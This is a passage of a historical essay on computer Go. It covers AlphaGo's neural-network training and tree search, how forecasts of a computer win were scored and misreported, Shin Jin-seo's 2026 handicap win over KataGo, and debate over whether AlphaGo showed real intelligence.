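Besides alpha-beta pruning, Hsu relied on null-move pruning. The program simulates a pass, which gives the opponent two moves in a row. If the program's position still looks good after a shallow search, it treats the line as good and stops searching it. Hsu estimated that the two methods together would reduce the effective number of moves per turn to about the fourth root of the actual number. For 200 moves, that is fewer than four, so a search twelve plies deep would cover only about 8 million positions.

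Each of those positions would still need evaluating, and Hsu thought that settling life and death might take up to a million further positions each time. He planned to store results from one part of the board and reuse them until a nearby move made them invalid. He counted on faster hardware for the rest. He expected a better chip to be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Linking 480 of these chips would multiply the speed by another 100, and ten years of progress would multiply it by 100 again, for a total of a million times Deep Blue's speed.

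Hsu's date was good, but programs reached champion level by a different method than he predicted. He had speculated that Monte Carlo techniques would not play a significant role in beating the best players. His forecast was right mainly because he expected some method to work soon.

### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery held a conference for the hundredth anniversary of Alan Turing's birth and invited 33 winners of its Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. When computers and Go came up in a panel discussion, Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, recalled a chess championship around 1980 where everyone but him had been far too optimistic about when a computer would beat the world champion.

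The moderator then asked the audience for a show of hands, starting at 90 years and counting down in tens. At the end he asked who expected it to take less than ten years. One man raised his hand, and people laughed.

The moderator polled the whole audience, and many people never raised a hand, so the poll does not support the claim, sometimes made, that none of 33 Turing Award winners foresaw AlphaGo. The question was also ambiguous, because "90 years" could mean "within 90 years" or "about 90 years". Under the first reading, an optimist should have raised a hand at once and kept it up. New hands went up at 50 years, so some people evidently understood it the second way. A fair number chose ten years, and some of them may have meant ten years or less.

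The audience seems to have been too pessimistic, and Thompson's story probably encouraged this pessimism. But it is impossible to tell from the vote what the prizewinners thought, or how many people expected a wait of decades. Zen was already 5 dan at the time, but it is unclear how many people in the room knew.

### Forecasts from 2014 and 2015

In 2014 Alan Levinovitz of Wired asked Coulom when a program would beat a professional without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz suggested in *The Mystery of Go* (2014) that even this might be too optimistic. Almost all programmers expected computers to win eventually, but many Go players were unsure.

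Coulom's forecast of ten years was more than double the four years that a four-stone gap implied at a stone a year. He knew the field as well as anyone, and progress had slowed. There was also some reason to think the last few stones would be harder to gain. The cognitive scientist Michael Harré had found that as players improve, their moves in a given local position become more predictable until the players approach professional strength, and then become less predictable, perhaps because professionals take more of the whole board into account.

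Schaeffer, by contrast, had become more hopeful. He told IEEE Spectrum in 2014 that it was plausible a computer would soon beat the grand masters, although ten years earlier he had not expected it in his lifetime. In early 2015, another researcher asked Michael Bowling, who had just led the team that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. The researcher published this answer only after AlphaGo's first win, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast printed in advance.

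The most accurate forecast came from Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, in a talk in Cambridge in February 2015. Charles Matthews, a 3-dan player who had once taught him Go, attended the talk and described it the next day in a forum thread, *Go and AI*. Matthews reported the announcement that Go would be a solved problem for artificial intelligence by about 2016. DeepMind apparently already had a program about as strong as Matthews, and had not built it by refining the usual methods.

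Several players on the forum were skeptical. Some took "solved" in the mathematical sense of knowing perfect play, which nobody expected soon. Others had read an early paper by DeepMind researchers and their colleagues about a neural network that predicted 55% of professionals' moves. One commenter objected that the network could still be weak, because the other 45% of its moves might include terrible ones. He added that it seemed to misjudge which groups were alive. He thought the work might be a real breakthrough, but "probably not by 2016".

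The objections were reasonable given what the players could see. Hassabis knew how quickly the unpublished program was improving, and his forecast was partly a plan, since he could decide how many people and computers worked on the program.

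## AlphaGo's win, Hut's reply and how the guess was retold

DeepMind published its method in *Nature* in January 2016, eleven months after the talk in Cambridge. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described how AlphaGo combined the Monte Carlo tree search of earlier programs with two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggested moves and a value network judged positions. Fotland had written rules by hand for both jobs.

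### Training the networks

A policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained one to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from the Go server KGS. For each position, the training adjusted the network to give the human's move a higher probability. The trained network predicted the human's move in 57% of positions not used in training, compared with 44% for the best result from other research groups.

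Popular moves don't always win, so DeepMind then copied the network and improved the copy through self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. If it won, the training made all its moves in that game slightly more probable, and if it lost, slightly less. This sometimes made a good move less probable because the game was lost, but over many games good moves turn up more often in wins. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 playouts for every move.

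The value network was harder to train. DeepMind first tried positions from the KGS games, labeled with the final results. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorized games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the self-play training positions.

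A single evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as averaging playouts by the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. Its programmers did not have to write rules for eyes, connections or influence.

### Searching with the networks

During a game, AlphaGo built a search tree. At each position in the tree, it selected the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P / (1 + N)

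Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. The factor c sets the size of the bonus. An untried move with a P of 20% gets a bonus 100 times as large as one with a P of 0.2%. The bonus halves after the first try and falls to a tenth of its original size after nine, so a move with poor results soon loses its advantage. The search therefore concentrates on a few plausible moves out of 200 or more, but it can still choose an unusual move if that move's evaluations are good enough.

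AlphaGo evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a single playout, in which a cruder policy chose each move in two millionths of a second. When its search time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

The original imitation network worked better for suggesting moves than the stronger network from self-play. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

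Running on one machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, with about five seconds per move. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. A larger version, spread over 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

### The matches

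The paper also reported that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one. The most famous move was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game, which almost all the commentators said no human would play. AlphaGo's imitation network put the probability of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026). AlphaGo played it because its search rated it highly. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. After three defeats, he won the fourth game and told reporters that he would not trade the win "for anything else in the world" (Fortune, 2016).

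In May 2017 an improved version beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player, by three games to none. Later that year DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned entirely by playing itself. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none, according to Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*. Levy had expected slow progress because experts could not explain what they knew, but AlphaGo Zero did not need their knowledge.

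### A jump, or more money and hardware?

Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* called AlphaGo's rise stunning and quite different from the ten-year effort that produced Deep Blue. Miles Brundage, the researcher who had asked Bowling for a forecast in 2015, argued between AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee that the advance was less sudden than it looked.

Brundage pointed out that other programs were already improving quickly with neural networks. An experimental version of Zen had briefly reached about 7 dan on KGS that January. A program by one or two Facebook researchers had gained two or three ranks in a few months and was a solid 5 dan. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project and more computing power than had been reported for any earlier Go program. In its own tests, changing the hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 points to well over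 3,000, a gain of more than three amateur ranks at 230 points per rank. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than its rivals on equal hardware, but that nobody could say by how much.

The handicap games suggest the difference was large. AlphaGo's larger version had 22 times as many graphics chips as the single-machine version but won 77% of their games, a lead of only about one rank. The single-machine version also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four stones, which puts it about five ranks ahead. Some of that lead came from its eight graphics chips, but the networks made those chips useful.

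Five ranks is about five years of progress at the usual rate of one stone a year, and the older programs had recently been improving more slowly than that. So AlphaGo was a jump, and much of it came from DeepMind's staff and computers.

### Hut's reply and a score for his guess

After the match in Seoul, Johnson asked Hut for his reaction. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut answered by email. "It's really stunning." Johnson quoted the reply in the New York Times article *To Beat Go Champion, Google’s Program Needed a Human Army* (2016).

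To measure how far off he was, we need a probability, and Hut never gave one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that he thought a win within a hundred years was as likely as not, and equally likely to come in any year if it had not come already. The chance in each year is then about 0.7%. From late July 1997 to the end of 2019 is 22.4 years, so the chance of a win before 2020 is

1 − 0.5<sup>22.4/100</sup> ≈ 0.144

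By comparison, the Foresight Exchange price in August 1997 implied a 60% chance of a computer champion before 2020. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened, so scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The table treats Levy's date of 2035 the same way as Hut's century.

| Forecast | Chance of a win before 2020 | Squared error |
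|---|---|---|
| Hut, with 100 years as the median | 14.4% | 0.73 |
| Levy, with 2035 as the median | 33.6% | 0.44 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 0.25 |
| Foresight Exchange | 60% | 0.16 |

Hut's score depends heavily on the assumptions. If "it may be a hundred years" only meant that a wait that long was possible, his median could have been 50 years, which would give a 27% chance of a win before 2020 and an error of 0.54. But assuming constant yearly odds favors a long forecast, because it makes a win as likely in the first year as in any later year if none has come yet. Someone who expected decades of work on one obstacle after another would have put the chance of a win before 2020 much lower than 14%.

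### From an astrophysicist to "AI experts"

People began retelling the guess before Lee had played AlphaGo. In January 2016 Smithsonian Magazine quoted Hut accurately, including his name, profession and "may be". It then said the moment had arrived "a hundred years or so ahead of schedule". Hut had not given a schedule, and even if he had firmly predicted 2097, a win in 2016 would have been 81 years early. The magazine was also writing about AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, who was far from the strongest human player.

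In March the news site Tech Insider went further, with a headline attributing the forecast to "AI experts", who had supposedly thought that a computer could not win until 2100. The article itself quoted Hut and identified him as an astrophysicist, which showed that the headline was wrong. It also quoted Elon Musk's remark that many experts had thought such a win was ten years away. Musk was describing recent opinion, not opinion in 1997, but the headline gave no sign that anyone had expected a shorter wait.

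The headline made Hut's error look like a failure of the whole field, although Levy and the enthusiasts of 1997 had expected computers to win much sooner. Johnson contributed to the confusion in a follow-up by calling the hundred-year estimate "the prevailing wisdom".

DeepMind's version was closer to the facts. The Nature paper described a win over a professional as "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Ten years later, Hassabis (2026) still wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo had won a decade before many experts thought possible. Coulom had said "maybe ten years" in 2014, but "at least" is stronger than "maybe", and Bowling and Yamashita had expected the win sooner.

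### Do computers still beat humans?

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo, a free program that many professionals train with. He received a two-stone handicap in every game. He lost the first, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. In September PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported the result but left the handicap out of its headline.

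The two stones were worth about 18 points. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz that the organizers had also turned off KataGo's special mode for handicap games and its ability to calculate during Shin's turns. Even so, Morse found the third game astonishing. Another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who start with two stones.

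Shin said that beating AI on even terms was impossible for now. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) gives the same reason for the handicap. Lee Sedol told an audience in Seoul in March 2026 that he had lost to modern programs even with a two-stone handicap.

In Morse's opinion, Shin calculated sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo. KataGo's great advantage was judging which of the resulting positions was better. This is almost the reverse of what people expected in 1997, when they thought computers would excel at calculation and struggle with judgment.

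KataGo's judgment has a serious gap that people can exploit without a handicap. In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to beat it. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo tends to treat the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The program was otherwise so weak that ordinary amateurs could beat it.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur who worked with the group, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program in 2023 without computer help during play. KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. This helped against the original attack, but in 2024 members of the same group trained new attackers that usually beat the retrained version too. KataGo's users still collect positions it misreads, mostly complicated life-and-death problems, for its training.

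Computers therefore still beat humans at Go in ordinary play, and are stronger than the very best players by about two stones or more. Pelrine's wins resemble Gailly's against Handtalk, except that Gailly was already roughly Handtalk's equal, while Pelrine would have had almost no chance against KataGo in a normal game.

### Was it a sign of real intelligence?

Johnson wrote in 1997 that a computer's victory over a Go champion would show that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". He thought so because Go seemed to need humanlike intuition. In 2016 he wrote, "That doesn't seem so true anymore," and added that AI was still far from matching the flexibility of the human mind.

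He quoted Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, who objected that AlphaGo recognized only patterns on Go boards and could not transfer what it knew even to a similar game with different rules. She also objected that it needed millions of examples to learn patterns that people seem to pick up from a few.

The first objection applied only in part to DeepMind's next programs. AlphaZero used a single method to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting from only the rules. It learned chess within hours and beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs. MuZero, published in 2020, did not need the rules and also learned Atari video games. The method was general, but the programs had to train separately for each game, so a network trained on Go could not play chess.

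General-purpose AI systems can do more than AlphaGo could. Hassabis says Gemini, Google's main AI model, can work with text, images, sound, video and computer code. One version reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using an approach that he says AlphaGo inspired. In March 2026 Lee Sedol asked an AI agent in ordinary language to make a Go program, and it finished in about 20 minutes. Kim reports in *Can't stop AI in Go* that after a few moves, Lee said the program felt stronger than AlphaGo. The agent presumably used an existing engine or network, since 20 minutes is very little time to train a strong one. Even so, it turned a written request into a working program, which AlphaGo could not have done.

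Mitchell's second objection has held up better. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but it needed millions of games against itself, and general-purpose models train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Once trained, though, these models can often take on a new task from a short instruction.

Johnson was right to withdraw the claim as he had meant it, because AlphaGo acquired excellent judgment about Go without any of the other abilities that come with such judgment in people. His sentence was more accurate as a hint about the next ten years. Lee called AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future" in a comment published with Hassabis's essay.

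AlphaGo's contribution to later progress is less certain. Hassabis credits it with showing that AI was ready for scientific problems, then discusses AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms. Dean, who teaches AlphaGo to students at Cornell, doubts that either system drew on AlphaGo's ideas, despite their names. Hassabis thinks that general intelligence will require more originality than AlphaGo's 37th move showed. His test is whether an AI could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.
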